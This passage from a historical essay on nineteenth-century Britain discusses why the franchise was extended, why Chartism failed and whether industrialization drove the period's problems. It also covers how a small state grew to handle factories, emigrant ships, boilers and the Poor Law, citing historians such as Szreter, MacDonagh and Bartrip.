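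The theory does not easily explain the acts of 1832 and 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving the vote to only some of the poor is no guarantee unless the poor then form a majority of voters. After 1832, about 80% of men still could not vote, including nearly all the labourers who had rioted. The theory can still explain 1832 if the dangerous group was the middle class, which might otherwise have led the workers in a revolt.

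Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), argue that existing voters can gain from a wider franchise even when nobody threatens them. When the electorate is small, politicians have more reason to buy support with jobs and favours. Imagine 100 voters who each pay £10 in tax. A candidate can spend the £1,000 on waterworks worth £15 to every voter, or give almost £20 each to the 51 he needs to win. He will choose the favours, although the average voter gets only £10 from them. With 1,000 voters, the same money would give each supporter he needs only about £2, so waterworks would win more votes. Most of the original 100 therefore have reason to support a wider franchise. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* offers a related account, in which the elite shares the vote when it cannot pay for a valuable public project alone.

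Chapman's finding that town councils spent less once the franchise was wide only partly supports this theory. Lizzeri and Persico's argument may hold for the limited extension of 1832 but is less convincing for 1884.

Party competition is a simpler explanation. The Whigs had favoured limited reform long before the Swing riots, partly because they expected respectable property owners to vote for them. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb made a similar case about the Reform Act of 1867, which a Conservative government passed.

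### What moved voters and MPs in 1831?

In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used the 1831 election to test whether fear of revolution won support for reform. Most of the Swing riots took place between the 1830 and 1831 elections, and most constituencies were market towns surrounded by farmland. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared these counts with the share of seats won there by Whigs and their Radical allies. They allowed for the 1826 election results, local MPs' earlier votes on reform, and the local economy.

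The average share of seats won by Whigs and Radicals rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. By the simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of this rise. When Aidt and Franck matched similar constituencies, the Whig and Radical share was about 14 percentage points higher in those with more than one riot nearby. Because the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, their third method uses travel time from Sevenoaks to predict how many riots a place had. Its estimates are large enough to explain the whole rise.

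The third method is the weakest, because places near Sevenoaks differed from distant ones in many other ways. The simpler comparisons are more convincing, because the riots do not predict the 1830 election results, which they probably would if they had merely happened in places that already leaned towards the Whigs. Aidt and Franck conclude that without the riots the Whigs would not have won their majority, and reform would have come later than 1832. They acknowledge that the election was only one of five points at which the bill could have failed, and that the election result does not explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform.

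The riots had less effect on MPs, who passed the bill by one vote in March 1831. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* finds that the rural riots made no measurable difference to how MPs voted. Violence in towns had some effect, but petitions and peaceful meetings for reform mattered more. MPs from counties that would gain seats were also more likely to support the bill. Aidt and Franck calculate that the bill would have lost without these influences, but two more votes against it would have been enough to defeat it, so this does not show that any of them was large.

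The two results are compatible because most MPs did not live in their constituencies, while many voters had seen the fires or knew a farmer who had lost his barn. Investors seem to have been worried too. Aidt and Franck cite work by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt showing that interest rates on British government debt rose before the act passed and fell right after.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues also report, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, that credible threats led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. But in Britain, the men who gained the vote in 1832 were mostly not those who had rioted. Aidt and Franck think frightened voters supported a limited reform to satisfy the middle-class reformers who might otherwise have joined the rioters.

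### Why did Chartism fail when reform passed in 1867?

That strategy helps to explain what happened in 1848. On 10 April the Chartists met on Kennington Common in south London, planning to march to Parliament with their third petition. Revolution had overthrown the French king in February, so the British government kept about 8,000 soldiers out of sight around the capital and swore in roughly 85,000 special constables, mostly middle-class volunteers. It allowed the meeting but banned the march. The Chartist leader Feargus O'Connor told the crowd to go home, and the petition went to Parliament by cab. He had claimed 5.7 million signatures, but Commons clerks counted fewer than 2 million, some of them obvious jokes or forgeries, and newspapers mocked the movement. The police arrested many of the remaining leaders that summer.

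Repressing the Chartists was easy and unlikely to fail. Many of the middle-class reformers who had campaigned alongside workers in 1832 now had votes and property to protect, and some served as special constables. Parliament had also removed two grievances by repealing the Corn Laws in 1846 and granting the ten-hour day in textile mills in 1847. The Chartists disagreed about whether to use force, and few were ready for a revolution. They also wanted much more than the reformers of 1832 had. Their Charter would have immediately raised the share of men who could vote from about 20% to nearly 100%.

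In 1866 the Liberals, successors to the Whigs, reopened reform by proposing to give the vote to better-off working men. Some of their MPs thought the bill went too far and joined the Conservatives to defeat it, and the government resigned. In July the Reform League, a campaign group with strong trade-union support, tried to hold a meeting in Hyde Park. The police closed the gates, and the crowd pushed down the railings and fought the officers.

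The Conservatives took office without a majority, and Benjamin Disraeli, who led them in the Commons, introduced his own reform bill in 1867. In May the Reform League met in Hyde Park again, defying a ban, and the government did not stop the meeting. Less than two weeks later Disraeli accepted an amendment giving the vote to tenants whose landlords paid their rates, which added several hundred thousand voters. The final act roughly doubled the electorate and went much further than the Liberal bill his party had defeated the year before.

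Party competition explains this better than fear of revolution. Disraeli needed votes from the other side to pass any bill, and he preferred a radical Conservative act to another Liberal victory. The agitation of 1866–67 probably affected the timing and kept reform on the agenda, but it was much less threatening than Chartism in 1839 or 1842. If the size of the threat had decided the matter, the Chartists should have won. Working men also seemed less dangerous by 1867, after twenty years of rising real wages. The Conservatives did not benefit immediately from the act, and they lost the election of 1868.

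The act of 1884 also depended on a bargain between the parties. The House of Lords held up a Liberal bill to extend the household vote to the counties, and Liberal politicians helped organize mass demonstrations against the Lords. The Conservative leader Lord Salisbury agreed to let the bill through in exchange for new constituency boundaries. The war was the main reason for the change in 1918, because the old residence rules would have kept many returning soldiers from voting.

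Parliament eventually met five of the Charter's six demands. It ended the property rule for MPs in 1858, introduced the secret ballot in 1872, made constituencies roughly equal in 1885 and began paying MPs in 1911. It gave all men the vote in 1918, eighty years after the Charter and ninety-nine years after Peterloo.

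## Was there really one driver?

In 1780 a committee of reformers in Westminster drew up all six demands that the Chartists would make in 1838. John Cartwright was already one of the best-known campaigners for votes for all men, and his brother Edmund did not patent his power loom until 1785. People were demanding the vote before there were power looms, so mechanization cannot have been the only cause of that demand. The same doubt applies to the other problems in the cluster, since children had always worked and riots were not new.

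### From growth to disruption to death

The best case for a single driver is the historian Simon Szreter's essay *Economic Growth, Disruption, Deprivation, Disease, and Death* (1997). Szreter argues that rapid economic growth always disrupts a society, and that disruption tends to lead to deprivation, disease and death without a political response. He rejects the common belief that growth more or less automatically makes people healthier. His driver is growth in general, of which machines were only a part, though the two are hard to separate in Britain after 1800.

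Szreter describes disruption to the environment, ideology, administration and politics. Environmental harm is the easiest to see. In *Health and Wealth*, Szreter lists water shortages, polluted air and diseases caused by work. Administration breaks down when officials lose track of the people they are supposed to help. In the fast-growing English towns, some migrants came to the authorities' notice only when they died and needed burial.

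Ideology also changed, and Szreter's main example is the Poor Law of 1834. The law halved spending on relief and was meant to send people without work to workhouses, which separated husbands from wives. Its supporters thought generous relief encouraged idleness. But people in the northern mill towns often lost their jobs because of slumps, and some parishes there refused to build workhouses. *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* (Bastos, 2024) finds that the official inquiries into the towns showed a related tension between liberal principles and the need for more government.

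Szreter argues that, in politics, small employers and workers stopped seeing their interests as shared. The shopkeepers and small landlords who dominated the town electorates after 1835 then refused to pay for sewers.

Deprivation follows when people lose their old sources of help before new ones exist. After 1834 a family in trouble might turn to a chapel, a considerate employer or a friendly society, whose members paid in regularly to insure one another against sickness. Newcomers without these had little to fall back on, and a slump could leave a whole town short of work for months. Poverty, crowding and dirty water then spread disease. Szreter points out that smallpox returned in the 1830s, about twenty years after vaccination had almost eliminated it.

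This theory explains both the cluster of problems and the slow response to them. The growth that filled the towns also weakened the institutions that should have looked after the townspeople.

Part of Szreter's evidence is that death rates were especially high in the cities where people were making the new wealth. Ignorance cannot explain why those cities did so little, because government statisticians had been publishing the death rates since around 1840. He also notes that towns began to invest heavily in sanitation only in the 1870s, after Parliament had widened the municipal franchise, and that life expectancy then started to rise. Finally, he points to places such as Costa Rica, Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala, where death rates fell before incomes grew quickly.

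The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks. Chapman's study of town spending suggests that poorer voters often opposed expensive improvements, and scarlet fever became less deadly in the same decade. Towns also grew extremely fast from 1780 to 1820 without becoming deadlier, which Szreter explains by arguing that the political breakdown came only after about 1820. He may be right, but that makes politics a separate cause unless growth also produced the breakdown, which is much harder to show.

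Another possibility is that growth did harm all along, but medicine masked the effect. Davenport notes that inoculation and then vaccination against smallpox played a significant part in the improvement before 1820, so deaths from other causes could have risen without raising the total. The historian Robert Woods argued that infections such as measles would spread more as towns grew, whatever their councils did. On his account, growth still contributed to urban deaths, but local politics had little to do with it.

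### Other causes of the same problems

Population growth is the most important rival explanation. According to *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, England's population doubled between 1740 and 1821, from 5.7 million to 11.5 million. This growth began decades before the first cotton mills and helps explain the crowded towns, low wages and large number of children looking for work.

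Population growth cannot explain where people went. Bristol, Norwich and York grew roughly in line with the country as a whole in the eighteenth century, while Liverpool grew from about 5,000 inhabitants in 1700 to 83,000 in 1801 and 376,000 by 1851. Trade and industry drew people to Liverpool, and may also have prevented a much worse crisis. The historian Tony Wrigley observed that in any earlier period, population growth of more than 1% a year would have brought falling wages and hunger.

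The wars with France, fought with short breaks from 1793 to 1815, closed export markets and raised taxes. They probably also slowed house-building by making timber and credit expensive. When the wars ended, soldiers came home to a slump. The wars therefore help explain the Luddite attacks of 1811–12 and the distress before Peterloo. They explain much less about Chartism or conditions in the towns of the 1840s, although interest on the war debt kept taxes high for decades.

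Bad harvests are a good explanation for why people rioted in one year rather than another, but they don't explain child labor or poor sanitation. Mills employed children whether bread was cheap or expensive, and harvests had no effect on where a town's sewage went.

Enclosure of the commons helps to explain the Swing riots and rural poverty, but it explains little about the grievances of stocking knitters in Nottingham or weavers in Manchester. Szreter thinks the old Poor Law had made changes like enclosure easier to accept, because labourers knew their parish would support them.

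Religious dissent mattered mainly for politics. Protestants outside the Church of England campaigned successfully for equal civil rights in 1828. Religious divisions also contributed to the distrust that held back spending in the new towns, but in Birmingham in the 1870s, Congregationalist, Unitarian and Quaker families led the campaign to spend more. Dissent can therefore help to explain both why spending was delayed and why it later rose, depending on what dissenters wanted at the time. It does not explain low wages or child labour.

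The French Revolution gave British radicals an example to follow and badly frightened the government. William Pitt had proposed a modest reform of Parliament as prime minister in 1785, but in the 1790s his government prosecuted reformers and banned trade unions. Parliament also raised the tax on newspapers in 1789 and 1797, hoping to dampen protest. The Revolution therefore helps explain why reform took until 1832 and why governments so readily used troops. It had nothing to do with the state of the water supply, and by itself it cannot explain why Chartism was so strong in the textile towns half a century later.

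### Three tests

Each of these causes helps explain only some of the problems. To judge how much industrialization added to each problem, we can ask whether the problem existed before mechanization, whether it was worse where industry grew fastest, and whether it also appeared in places with little industry.

| Problem | Before mechanization? | Worse where industry grew fastest? | In places with little industry? | Verdict |
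| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory hours and discipline | Hardly, apart from a few silk mills | Yes | No | Created |
| Slow wage growth | Yes | Only in trades that lost work to machines | Yes, in southern farming counties | Mostly accompanied |
| Child labour | Yes, on farms and in homes | Yes, in textile districts | Yes, farms employed more boys than cotton mills | Enlarged |
| Deadly towns | Yes, often with higher death rates | Sometimes | Yes, including old cities such as Norwich | Enlarged |
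| Unrest | Yes, especially food riots | Sometimes | Yes, in farming counties | Enlarged |
| Demands for the vote | Yes, by 1780 | Yes, from about 1815 | Yes, among London craftsmen in the 1790s | Accompanied at first, later enlarged |

Industry ruined some trades, such as handloom weaving, but raised pay in others. The agricultural writer James Caird, who toured England in 1850–51, found that farm labourers earned over a third more in the northern counties than in the southern ones. He attributed the difference to nearby mines and factories, which competed for workers. A fast-growing population held wages down everywhere, though in Allen's model technology played a larger part.

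It is harder to judge whether industrialization made towns deadlier. In four small market towns that Davenport mentions, between 209 and 270 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year in the period 1675–1749. Liverpool's rate in 1838–44 fell within that range, so industrial cities were no deadlier for babies than some market towns had been a century earlier. Norwich, an old cathedral city with a declining cloth trade, lost 249 of every 1,000 babies in 1838–44, compared with 235 in Manchester. However, children aged one to four were much safer in Norwich than in Manchester, so industrialization may still have made towns deadlier for them.

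*Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* tested the effect of growth more directly, using data from 307 towns in the epidemic of 1848–49. Towns that had grown faster since 1811 were not measurably more or less likely to have a severe outbreak, defined as at least one death per 1,000 inhabitants. After allowing for size, location and waterways, the odds of a severe outbreak in textile towns were about a third of those in other towns. Fast streams from the Pennine hills powered the mills in many of these textile towns and supplied fairly clean water.

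Towns on coal-bearing rock had about twice the odds of cholera. Mining may have contributed, because draining a mine could dry up local wells and force people to use dirtier water. Since industry gathered near coal, this result gives some support to the view that industrialization was to blame. But cholera depends mainly on the water supply. Infant diarrhoea, which spread in several other ways, was worst in manufacturing towns and certain ports.

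Factories contributed little to London's sanitary crisis. Until 1815 householders were not allowed to connect their drains to the sewers. Once they could, many better-off families installed flush toilets, and the sewers carried the waste into the rivers that supplied much of the city's piped water. By 1828 the water companies served more than 150,000 households. London was the largest manufacturing centre in Britain, but its economy was much more varied than Manchester's. Its water became dangerous because the city was huge and had adopted modern plumbing before anyone knew how to treat sewage.

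The Swing riots took place mostly in farming counties, but many of the rioters were breaking threshing machines, so the riots are evidence against factories as the driver and in favour of mechanization. Food riots are a better example of unrest without machines. They were common in bad years throughout the eighteenth century, including 1766, when very few people worked in mills.

Comparing places has a serious weakness as a test. It understates what mechanization did, because the effects of machines spread far beyond the towns that had them. A farm labourer's wife who had spun yarn at home could lose her income to a mill two hundred miles away. Her village would count as a place with little industry, so her poverty would wrongly appear unrelated to machines.

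The evidence fits two drivers better than one. Population growth would have put pressure on wages, housing and poor relief even without machines. Mechanization created factory work, destroyed some older trades and concentrated much of the growing population in a few districts. The old political system made both harder to deal with, but it predated both, so it was more an obstacle to solving the problems than a driver of them. Szreter's theory is still useful for explaining how the problems made one another worse, but it is less convincing as a claim that they had a single origin.

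### Slow the machines or treat the effects?

Some workers targeted the driver itself, the machines. In 1779 crowds in Lancashire destroyed spinning machines. The county's magistrates agreed that the machines had caused the riots but thought the machines had benefited the county. They reasoned that other counties would take the trade if Lancashire stopped using machines, and that foreign countries would take it if Parliament banned them. The following year, the House of Commons rejected a petition from the cotton workers.

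The wool workers had a stronger legal case. A 1552 law banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of woollen cloth before croppers trimmed it. The croppers asked Parliament to enforce the ban, but Parliament suspended the old laws on the woollen trade in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. Yorkshire croppers began breaking machines less than three years later. Governments then treated the consequences separately, with different laws for mills, towns and the vote.

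There were good reasons to refuse a general halt. The population was growing so fast that slower mechanization could have meant lower wages and more hunger, as Wrigley's observation suggests. A halt would not have cleaned London's water or given Manchester a member of Parliament. It would also have been hard to maintain. Britain banned the export of textile machinery, but in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, emigrated to the United States and built similar machines from memory. Szreter emphasizes the harm growth can do, but he does not think societies should give it up, because people everywhere want to escape poverty.

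The case for slowing down is stronger if it means giving people time to adjust. The number of handloom weavers fell from 227,000 in 1832 to 60,000 in 1845, a loss of 167,000 in thirteen years. Suppose a weaver typically worked for forty years and nobody new joined the trade. About 5,700 would then have retired each year, or 74,000 over the thirteen years, so the other 93,000 would have had to leave before retirement. Retirement alone would have taken about 29 years to shrink the trade as much.

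This calculation assumes that Parliament could have kept newcomers out, which it never tried to do. Weavers' pay had also collapsed before most of the power looms arrived, so a delay without a minimum wage might have kept more people in a miserable trade for longer. Mechanization did slow on some farms, but only after a wave of violence. In parts of southern England, farmers gave up their threshing machines after the Swing riots and took years to bring them back, which preserved some winter work for labourers.

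Treating each effect separately also had a drawback, because a remedy for one could make another worse. According to Szreter, the 1834 cut in poor relief left townspeople more dependent on their own congregations and less willing to pay for one another's drains.

Szreter recommends building institutions that help with many problems at once, as a middle course between slowing growth and treating its effects one by one. He names three: official registration of every person, freedom for citizens to organize and elect local governments, and collective provision for health and security. In England and Wales, for example, Parliament created civil registration in 1836, partly because dissenters wanted official records that did not depend on the Church of England. Registration soon gave public health reformers death rates for every district, and by the late 1840s many nine-year-olds looking for mill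 work had an official record of their age.

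## How did a small state handle several problems at once?

Central government had very few people to build institutions like civil registration. Abramovitz and Eliasberg count only 1,628 civil servants in general administration in 1851, after twenty years of reform. The Board of Trade employed 103 people, 24 of whom were messengers, porters and office-keepers. The Poor Law Board had 84 staff and the General Board of Health had 30. Just 23 inspectors covered all the factories and mines. Local government was small too, and 59% of its workers were policemen.

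The state was small, but it had taken on mills, mines, towns, paupers, prisons and emigrants. Historians have argued since the 1950s about how that happened, and much of the argument concerns emigrant ships.

### MacDonagh's five stages

The historian Oliver MacDonagh (1958), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, argued that government grew through a process nobody had planned. He drew his evidence from the Passenger Acts, the laws on ships carrying emigrants, mostly to North America. Shipowners made more money by packing people in tightly and supplying little food. MacDonagh's model has five stages:

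| Stage | What happens | On the emigrant ships |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure and prohibition | A scandal leads Parliament to ban an abuse, without proper means of enforcement | Acts of 1803 and 1828, with customs officers left to enforce the second |
| Appointed officers | The ban fails, so the government appoints people to enforce it | A naval lieutenant named Low at Liverpool in 1833; ten port officers by 1837 |
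| Central supervision | The officers press for stricter laws and a central body | Colonial Land and Emigration Commission, 1840; act of 1842 |
| Repeated amendment | Officials learn more about the problem and stop expecting one law to solve it | Further acts between 1847 and 1855 |
| Official discretion | Officials gain the power to make rules and use their own judgement | Wider powers for the emigration service in the 1850s |

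The rules became stricter in small steps. The 1828 act allowed 300 passengers on a 400-ton ship, and the 1835 act reduced that to 240. The minimum supply of bread or flour for each passenger rose from 50 lb to 70 lb. The 1842 act gave every passenger ten square feet of deck space and 7 lb of food a week. It also named the port officers as its enforcers, nine years after Low had started work.

In MacDonagh's account, each stage follows from the failure of the one before. Officers in the field discover why a law isn't working, and their reports give Parliament a reason to change it. Government could grow this way even if ministers didn't believe in a larger state, and it could grow, he wrote, "beyond the control or comprehension of anyone in particular". He limited the model to the years 1825–75 and did not claim that any department had followed it exactly.

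The laws on textile mills fit the model fairly well, with weak bans in 1802 and 1819, inspectors in 1833 and an act to close loopholes in 1844. But governments could also undo regulations. Parliament lifted the limits on emigrant ships in 1827, after a committee decided that they raised fares and discouraged emigration. That year disease killed more than 800 of the 11,000 people in Halifax, Nova Scotia, where many emigrants landed. Parliament brought back weaker limits in 1828.

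### Ideas, interests and individuals

MacDonagh thought that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and his followers had done little to make government grow, and may have held it back. Bentham judged laws by whether they increased the total happiness of the people they affected. This principle could justify either leaving people alone or interfering with them. Newsome, in *Verdict of history*, describes the result as a paradox, because a theory that favoured individual freedom became a programme of legislation.

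In *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, a reply to MacDonagh's article of the same main title, Parris (1960) objected that people can act on ideas without knowing where they came from. An official who had never read Bentham might still think inspection was the obvious answer because Benthamites had made the idea familiar. Parris also stressed the role of individuals. Three people had suggested appointing emigration officers between 1831 and 1833, so the failure of a law does not fully explain why the officers were appointed. London's police force of 1829 likewise owed a good deal to proposals by Bentham and others, and to Robert Peel, the minister who created it.

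Jenifer Hart made a broader attack in a 1965 article subtitled "A Tory Interpretation of History". She thought MacDonagh and several other historians made reform look almost automatic, as if conditions became intolerable and the state then responded. This account left out the people who fought for and against each reform, and it didn't explain why people came to find something intolerable after putting up with it for decades.

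Dunkley's *Emigration and the State, 1803–1842* (1980) re-examines MacDonagh's case and finds plenty of outside pressure. The standards in the 1803 act were so strict that enforcing them would have ruined the passenger trade. Dunkley points out that groups such as the Highland Society wanted to stop people from leaving, whereas MacDonagh considered the act humanitarian. A. C. Buchanan, a merchant who traded between Londonderry and North America and owned mills in Canada, drew up a plan for government intervention in 1827, helped to shape the 1828 act, and became the government's agent in Quebec. Colonists there protested about arriving emigrants, especially after cholera killed a tenth of the city's people in 1832. Liverpool's leaders also asked for an officer, and a correspondent later reported that Low's work had "greatly relieved" the parish.

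Dunkley is more convincing than MacDonagh about how the process started, since merchants, colonists and Liverpool ratepayers all had something to gain from regulation. But Dunkley also found that in 1842 the port officers persuaded the commissioners to propose stricter rules than the commissioners had intended, as MacDonagh's model predicts for the later stages. MacDonagh himself moved towards his critics. He wrote in 1977 that ideas and political pressure had contributed to the growth of government, along with technical expertise, according to Kamenka (1989) in *Capitalism, Socialism and Bureaucracy*.

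### How much could inspectors achieve?

MacDonagh and Parris thought inspectors were very important, and another historian called the period "the age of the inspector". Bartrip (1982), in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, was more sceptical about what inspectors had achieved. Inspectors did not always succeed. In the 1850s the factory inspectors tried to make mill owners put guards around dangerous machinery, but the owners formed an association to resist, and Parliament relaxed the rules in 1856.

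Inspectorates also had too few people to cope when anything went wrong, even forty years after the first inspectors started work. In February 1873, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP complained that the law on small workshops was "a dead letter" in some populous districts. The Home Secretary admitted that enforcement there was poor and blamed this largely on unusual levels of sickness among the sub-inspectors. Factory inspectors had taken over the workshops from local authorities only two years earlier.

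### Why did Parliament leave boilers alone?

Exploding steam boilers are a difficult case for MacDonagh's model. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports that boilers killed 390 people between 1863 and 1868, while 244 railway passengers died in the same period. By the 1850s, boilers were killing more people than all the accidents in the textile mills under the Factory Acts. MacDonagh used the Factory Act of 1844 as a prime example of intolerable conditions leading to reform. If the number of deaths made conditions intolerable, we would expect Parliament to have regulated boilers too.

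In 1817 a Commons committee investigated steamboat explosions. In the 1850s the engineer William Fairbairn and others in Manchester set up an association to inspect its members' boilers, and private companies began to offer insurance with inspection. MPs introduced a bill in 1864 to compensate the families of people killed through an owner's neglect, and further bills followed in 1869 and 1871. A Commons committee took evidence in 1870 but ran out of time before the session ended, so the House reappointed it in 1871. The committee wanted the law to hold owners responsible for explosions and did not propose government inspection.

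The Trades Union Congress, the national body for trade unions, took up the problem of boiler explosions in the 1870s. An act of 1882 provided for official investigations of explosions, including those that killed nobody. But regular examinations of factory boilers, which could catch a worn-out boiler before it exploded, became a legal requirement only in 1901.

Boilers usually killed people a few at a time. In 1863 there were at least 48 explosions and 76 deaths. In contrast, explosions at the Oaks colliery in Yorkshire killed about 360 people over two days in December 1866, nearly as many as boilers killed nationwide in six years. A disaster on that scale was much harder for politicians to ignore. The private inspection schemes also gave politicians a reason to wait, although the most careless owners were probably the least likely to join.

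Hart's criticism of MacDonagh therefore seems right. Whether people found a danger intolerable depended on who noticed it, who campaigned about it and whether there seemed to be an alternative to government action.

### Tools that Parliament could use again

Parliament could use the same methods for different problems. One was the royal commission, a group appointed by the government to investigate a subject and recommend what to do. Commissions let ministers use people outside the civil service. Twenty-six assistant commissioners visited about 3,000 parishes for the Poor Law inquiry of 1832–34. The factory commission began in April 1833 and reported in June, and Parliament passed the Factory Act in August.

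Commissions printed their evidence, so newspapers and campaigners could use it too. In May 1842 a commission published drawings of women and children dragging coal through mines. Within three months Parliament banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground. But published evidence did not guarantee help, as the handloom weavers had found. Commissions could also choose evidence to suit their conclusions, and historians have often accused the Poor Law commission of doing so.

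Civil registration was useful for much more than the records dissenters had wanted. Under the Public Health Act of 1848, its death records determined where the central government could impose a local board of health. Smallpox vaccination became compulsory for babies in 1853, and registrars then told parents about the requirement when they registered a birth.

Parliament copied the salaried inspector more often than any other tool. It introduced inspectors for factories in 1833, workhouses in 1834, prisons in 1835, schools in 1839, railways in 1840 and mines in 1843. It added inspectors for public health in 1848, the police in 1856 and alkali works, whose acid fumes killed crops and trees, in 1863. Some inspectors moved between fields. Hugh Seymour Tremenheere, for example, inspected schools before he became the first inspector of mines.

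Factory inspectors had to catch and prosecute offenders, but inspectors of schools and police could rely on grants, which central government paid to schools and police forces that met its standards. Abramovitz and Eliasberg note that from 1856 every county had to have a paid police force, which received a grant only if the Home Office's inspectors certified that it was efficient. Grants made it easier to influence local authorities, but they only worked where government was willing to spend money.

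### Six large reforms in four years

The years 1832 to 1836 show how much this small state could do. Parliament passed six major reforms, most of which left the work to people outside the central departments:

| Reform | How ministers prepared it | Who carried it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reform Act, 1832 | A small committee of Whig politicians wrote the first draft | Local officials, who drew up lists of voters |
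| Abolition of slavery, 1833 | Ministers negotiated with planters after a long public campaign and a slave revolt in Jamaica | Colonial governments and special magistrates |
| Factory Act, 1833 | Royal commission | Four inspectors and their assistants |
| New Poor Law, 1834 | Royal commission | Three commissioners, with locally elected guardians |
| Municipal Corporations Act, 1835 | Royal commission | Elected councils in 178 towns |
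| Civil registration, 1836 | Commons committee | Local registrars |

Delegating saved central government a great deal of work. The New Poor Law grouped about 15,000 parishes into some 600 unions, each with its own board of guardians. Registration could then use the unions as its districts. Almost forty years later, Parliament put the same boards in charge of public health in the countryside. The disadvantage was that local people decided how energetically to carry out a reform, as the slow progress on sewers showed.

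The main change between the quiet 1820s and the busy 1830s was political. The election after the Reform Act gave the Whigs a huge majority, while the number of civil servants had hardly changed. Parliament also spent heavily on one reform, the abolition of slavery. It paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, around 40% of a year's government spending, and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. A government with enough support in Parliament could therefore find time and money for several large problems at once.

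### When one reform made another harder

The New Poor Law solved one problem but made others worse. Under the old system, parishes often gave money or food to poor people in their own homes, including some with low-paid jobs. The commission of 1832–34 argued that this relief kept wages low. Under the new law, life on relief was supposed to be less attractive than that of the poorest independent labourer. The usual method was to offer able-bodied people only a place in a workhouse.

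Szreter estimates that spending on relief fell from about 2% of national income to 1%. The total dropped from roughly £7 million in 1832 to £4 million in 1837. Judged only by savings to ratepayers, the law was a quick success, but many northern unions went on paying people at home.

The commissioners started in the rural south, where good harvests made the change easier. They reached the northern textile towns in 1837, just as trade collapsed. Crowds attacked officials and stopped guardians from meeting. Richard Oastler, a leader of the campaign for a ten-hour day, also became a leader of the protests against the Poor Law. Many of the protesters soon joined the Chartists. They had already lost faith in the new Parliament. In 1835 a witness told the Commons committee on handloom weavers that workers saw the Reform Act as a measure to join the middle and upper classes to the government.

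The Poor Law gave people in several trades the same grievance and someone to blame for it. It was not the main cause of Chartism, because the slump would have caused trouble in the north anyway. The law also made more work for Parliament. In 1845 newspapers reported that hungry inmates of the workhouse at Andover, in Hampshire, were eating scraps from the rotting bones they had to crush for fertilizer. A Commons committee spent months on the scandal, and in 1847 Parliament replaced the commissioners with a new Poor Law Board under a minister.

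Religion caused a different kind of delay. In 1843 the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, introduced a factory bill that would have cut children's hours and set up schools for them, partly funded by local taxes and controlled by the Church of England. Dissenters, who had won equal civil rights only fifteen years earlier, organized petitions against the bill with about two million signatures. Graham changed the education clauses, then withdrew them, and finally gave up the whole bill for that year.

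The Factory Act of 1844 included the shorter hours, so the quarrel delayed them by a year. It delayed state schools for much longer. Parliament did not set up a national system until 1870, 27 years after Graham's bill, and religious rivalry remained one of the main obstacles. Until then the government gave grants, very small at first, to schools run by religious societies. Abramovitz and Eliasberg quote a complaint from early in Queen Victoria's reign that Parliament had voted £30,000 for education and £70,000 for royal stables. Prussia was spending £600,000 a year on schools.

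Conflict over one issue could also help another. In May 1846 the Commons rejected a ten-hour bill by 203 votes to 193. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in June, and in 1847 a ten-hour bill passed easily, with help from landowners who wanted revenge on the manufacturers for repeal. William Aydelotte, who analysed 114 votes in the Parliament of 1841–47, found that the interests of old and new wealth often clashed. Factory laws were one of the subjects on which MPs from the same party disagreed.

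Revenge was one of several reasons the bill passed. Trade was bad in 1847, and many mills were already working short hours, so a ten-hour limit would cost their owners little at first. The new prime minister, Lord John Russell, also supported shorter hours. Still, the ten-hour campaigners benefited from a dispute over the Corn Laws that they had not started.

### Was the state overloaded?

If problems in a cluster compete for the same decision-makers, some reforms should have failed because ministers and MPs were too busy. Two public health bills may be examples. Lord Lincoln introduced a bill on the health of towns late in the session of 1845, but it went no further during the fight over the Corn Laws in 1846. Lord Morpeth tried again in 1847 and ran out of time in a session dominated by the Irish famine. His Public Health Act passed in 1848. Overload may have delayed sanitary reform by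 up to three years, although Morpeth's bill also had many opponents who were happy to use up time.

Individual officials could be overworked too. In the late 1830s T. F. Elliot was in charge of emigration at the Colonial Office, and MacDonagh blamed the slow progress of reform partly on his workload. The office was small, and even in 1851 it had only 49 staff. Dunkley's evidence suggests that protecting emigrants was also a low priority. The government's instructions to the emigration commission it set up in 1840 filled seven large pages and mentioned the protection of emigrants only once.

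This is weak evidence of overload. A better test would count the bills that ministers dropped for lack of time each year and compare the busiest sessions with the quiet ones. Without that count, it is hard to distinguish a lack of time from a lack of interest. Abramovitz and Eliasberg give other reasons why government grew slowly: few people could vote, many politicians believed the state should do little, and officials often lacked the information to understand a problem or the knowledge to solve it.

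Parliament could also handle many bills at once when someone pushed for them. In 1846, the year of Corn Law repeal, it passed more than 250 railway acts. Small committees examined the bills, and the companies paid for the lawyers, surveyors and plans. Nobody had a similar financial interest in sewers for the poor. The Commons refused to consider the Chartist petitions because MPs opposed what the Chartists wanted, not because they lacked time.

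### How long were the response lags?

The table measures each lag from the year when an official inquiry, a bill or a major campaign made the problem public. The remedy is the first measure that reached most of the people affected and had some means of enforcement:

| Problem | Made public | First law | Effective remedy | Years to first law | Years to remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
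| Children in textile mills | 1784, Manchester magistrates call for limits | 1802 | 1836, inspectors enforce the 1833 act | 18 | 52 |
| Workers' bargaining rights | 1808, minimum-wage bill | 1824 | 1875, peaceful picketing becomes legal | 16 | 67 |
| Schooling for the poor | 1818, Commons committee reports | 1870 | 1880, attendance becomes compulsory | 52 | 62 |
| Emigrant ships | 1827, deaths in Halifax | 1828 | 1855, last major Passenger Act of the period | 1 | 28 |
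| Votes for working men | 1838, People's Charter | 1867 | 1918, almost all men can vote | 29 | 80 |
| Water and sewers | 1842, Chadwick's report | 1848 | 1875, duties become compulsory everywhere | 6 | 33 |
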